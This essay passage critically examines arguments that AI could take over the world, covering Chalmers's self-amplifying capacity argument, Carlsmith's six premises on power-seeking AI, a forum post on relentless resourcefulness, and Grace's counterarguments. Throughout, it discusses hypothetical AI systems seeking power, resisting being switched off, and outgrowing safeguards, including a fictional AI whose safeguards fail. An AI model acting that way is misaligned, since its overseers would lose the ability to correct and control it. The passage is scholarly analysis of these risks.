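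Müller and Cannon object that wide-ranging thought might change a machine's goals. Vinding objects that even if its goals never changed, thought of any kind might not be enough to reach them. His example exaggerates this, since a head that can talk might persuade someone to carry it away from the lion, and an AI that can send messages or operate a computer is in an even better position. But he also asks which cognitive abilities matter most for taking over the world, and how anyone is likely to create them. One can answer him with an argument that names particular abilities, and that argument may not need the word "intelligence".

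### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first argues in the usual terms that AI will become more intelligent than us and then build something more intelligent still. Then he restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing or that anyone can measure it. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that a system can use to create systems with more of the same capacity. Programming ability might be an example. H is some other capacity that we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

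1. We can create systems with more G than we have.
2. Each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. A large enough increase in G brings an increase in H.
4. So G and H will rise far beyond human levels, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities.

Suppose each generation of systems has 10 percent more G than the last. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times the human level. If H becomes superhuman only when G has risen a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

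None of the premises is true by definition, and Chalmers takes care not to make the conclusion true by definition either. He notes that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "something stops these systems" covered anything that might prevent the explosion. So he counts only what keeps a system from using an ability it has, such as a war or a decision not to build a successor.

Whether the premise about proportionate increases holds also depends on the choice of scale. A score that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 grows tenfold each time, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so it first doubles and then grows by only half. Anyone could therefore make the premise true or false by choosing the scale afterwards. Chalmers restricts his original argument to measures that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence, and the restated version needs a similar restriction for G.

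The premise about proportionate increases probably needs evidence the most of the three, because the gains could keep shrinking, as they could in Good's intelligence explosion. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth assumptions like this one lack support, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the reasons for doubt. Researchers could test the premise by measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to building the next. In October 2026, two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which is a small piece of evidence of this kind.

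The link between G and H also needs evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations we don't see in humans. Programming ability might then improve greatly while persuasion stayed poor. Chalmers agrees that the strength of the link is an open question. His fallback is that G need only bring the ability to build systems with H. For example, a superb programmer with no social skills might still write a program that has them.

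Chalmers mentions the capacity to take over the world as one possible H. He also assumes that someone with the capacity to do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Together, these make it close to a tautology that a system with the capacity to take over the world would do so if it wanted to and circumstances were favourable. The substantive claim is that better programming, or whatever G is, would eventually bring that capacity.

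Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is more powerful because of what other people have discovered, built and organised. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to produce better weapons than a whole society.

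Her point applies to building AI too. Chalmers's argument starts with "us", but a large field of people creates AI systems, and a machine could be a better designer than any of them and still be worse than all of them together. Grace allows for exceptions where progress depends on the few most capable people. She also guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. If so, enough of these machines could overcome her objection. She thinks the usual argument leaves out the empirical questions of how much thinking AI systems would do in total and how much of it would go towards taking power.

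### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the problem in another way. He says in a footnote that by "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, not better at optimizing or achieving objectives in general. He invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute the list. His argument relies instead on AI systems with three properties.

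A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Such tasks include scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat and a robot that twitches at random don't. A system has *strategic awareness* if it could use its model to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off. AlphaGo lacks this because its model covers only the Go board.

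Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070.

| Premise | Status | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | Needs evidence | Results on the listed tasks, with tests of planning and awareness |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use them. | Needs evidence | Such systems doing better work than people with simpler AI tools |
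| It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | Needs evidence | Studies of how training shapes goals |
| Some will seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion worth. | Needs evidence | Systems seeking power in tests or in use |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Needs evidence | Signs that people can't detect and correct such behaviour |
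| That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | Partly a matter of definition | A view about what humanity's future is worth, and what the machines would do with it |

An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If having potential meant having power, the last premise would be true by definition. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power, so the premise also depends on a judgement about value.

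Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability also includes some success, because he picks out the tasks by the power they bring. Whenever a system does these tasks well enough, then, somebody gains power, but not necessarily the system. Grace suggests that companies would sell most of what their AI systems produce and that the money would go to the owners. A machine could then be the best military strategist in the world and have no more power than before. Carlsmith himself says that his standard may include systems that aren't very threatening.

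He put the overall risk at about 5 percent in April 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later. In the 2021 estimate, he gave the first premise a probability of about 65 percent. This implies a probability of about 8 percent that the other five are all true if the first is. Most of his doubt was therefore about what would happen after such machines became possible.

Those later steps are also where Grace's objections are strongest. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would help her get it, but it would be so difficult that it isn't worth considering. Seizing power is an absurd way to pursue most human goals. It would be a machine's obvious choice only if it were vastly easier for the machine than for us, and nobody has shown how much easier it would be. She also thinks employers may avoid machines whose motives they can't check, even if those machines are good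 at the job.

Recent philosophical work supports her doubts about motives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that none of the leading arguments that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power establishes a strong enough claim for an argument like Carlsmith's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that critics have revealed the lack, so far, of a satisfactory general proof. A missing proof isn't evidence that machines would be harmless, and experiments may settle the matter before a proof does. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to claims that researchers can investigate. For example, it pairs strategic awareness with whether a system knows that it is an AI and can tell training from real use.

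### Relentless, creative resourcefulness

A late 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, proposes dropping the word "intelligence" from arguments about AI taking over. The author, who calls himself Ray, says he worries about a machine with three traits. It is relentless if it keeps trying after it fails. It is resourceful if it looks for many possible resources and uses them in unusual ways. It is creative if it can see a situation in an entirely new way.

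The post offers a replacement word, not a complete argument. If we put that word into the usual argument, the premises are that someone will build a machine with far more of these traits than any human, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will find a way round whatever we do to stop it. None of these is true by definition. The third doesn't follow from having the traits, because a relentless inventor can try something new every day of her life and still never build a perpetual-motion machine.

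Ray gives examples from his own life. Annoyed by a loud film, he began planning how to change the volume in every cinema in the country, then asked the staff at the front desk to turn the film down, and they did. He also tried to start a movement that would supply assistants to everyone who works on catastrophic risks. The movement never happened, but he found one good assistant. He says this habit of mind has helped him but hasn't yet brought him power. These are only anecdotes, but they show that someone can measure the traits separately from the success they are supposed to bring.

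One claim in the post is close to a tautology. Ray attributes to Yudkowsky the idea that superintelligence "in the limit" must have these traits in enormous amounts. A machine without them would eventually get stuck and give up. Someone could then build a more resourceful one, so the first machine wasn't the limit. This is nearly true by the meaning of "limit", but it doesn't show that anyone will get near the limit or that earlier machines will be resourceful.

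Ray thinks the language models of the time mostly lacked these traits and relied on broad knowledge and pattern matching instead. He suggests trying to get useful thinking out of AI while keeping these traits mostly absent. Readers replied that persistence is easy to add and that models lack discernment, since they often keep trying increasingly hopeless things. Both descriptions may be out of date, because models have improved quickly since then. Researchers could check by giving a model a problem whose obvious solutions all fail, then counting the different approaches it tries and noting whether it recognises the promising ones.

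The post also discusses the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. While working for hours on hard mathematics problems, the AI invents new ways of thinking because they help with the mathematics. Its safeguards fail because its developers built them to recognise its old ways of thinking. Ray concludes that training a machine to keep looking for solutions affects its behaviour more widely than training it to respect limits. A story isn't evidence for this, but the claim is testable. If he is right, models should break their rules more often the longer they work on a hard problem, even when nobody has rewarded them for it.

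Grace suggests why companies might not want such machines. She describes systems that reliably bring about some result without looking for strange new ways to do it, such as a robot that tidies a house by following a huge list of reflexes. Employers often prefer people who do their jobs predictably to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She also notes that gathering resources is worthwhile only for goals that reach far into the future, so a player in a timed chess game shouldn't stop to make investments. But she recognises that companies also have reasons to want machines that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective, so they may end up preferring either kind.

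### The same argument about companies

Grace tests the risk argument by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and have abilities far beyond any individual's. By the same reasoning, they should already have taken control of the future from us. They cause problems, but few people expect them to wipe us out. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for the difference, such as that corporations consist of people, but says the argument about AI then has to include those reasons.

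Chalmers's version doesn't mention them. Companies have long used their engineers to build tools that make those engineers better, without an explosion. He could reply that their gains have been too small to meet his premise about proportionate increases, but that would make evidence for the premise even more important.

Carlsmith's version does better because it explicitly counts companies as human. A large company does seem to have all three properties, since it beats the best individual at research and engineering, makes plans, and understands what money and influence can do for it. Carlsmith's reason for counting companies as human is that human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A company run entirely by machines would differ in both respects.

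How different a company run by machines would be depends on what restrains companies now. Courts, customers and competitors could still restrain it, but it would have no employees to refuse an order or report a crime.
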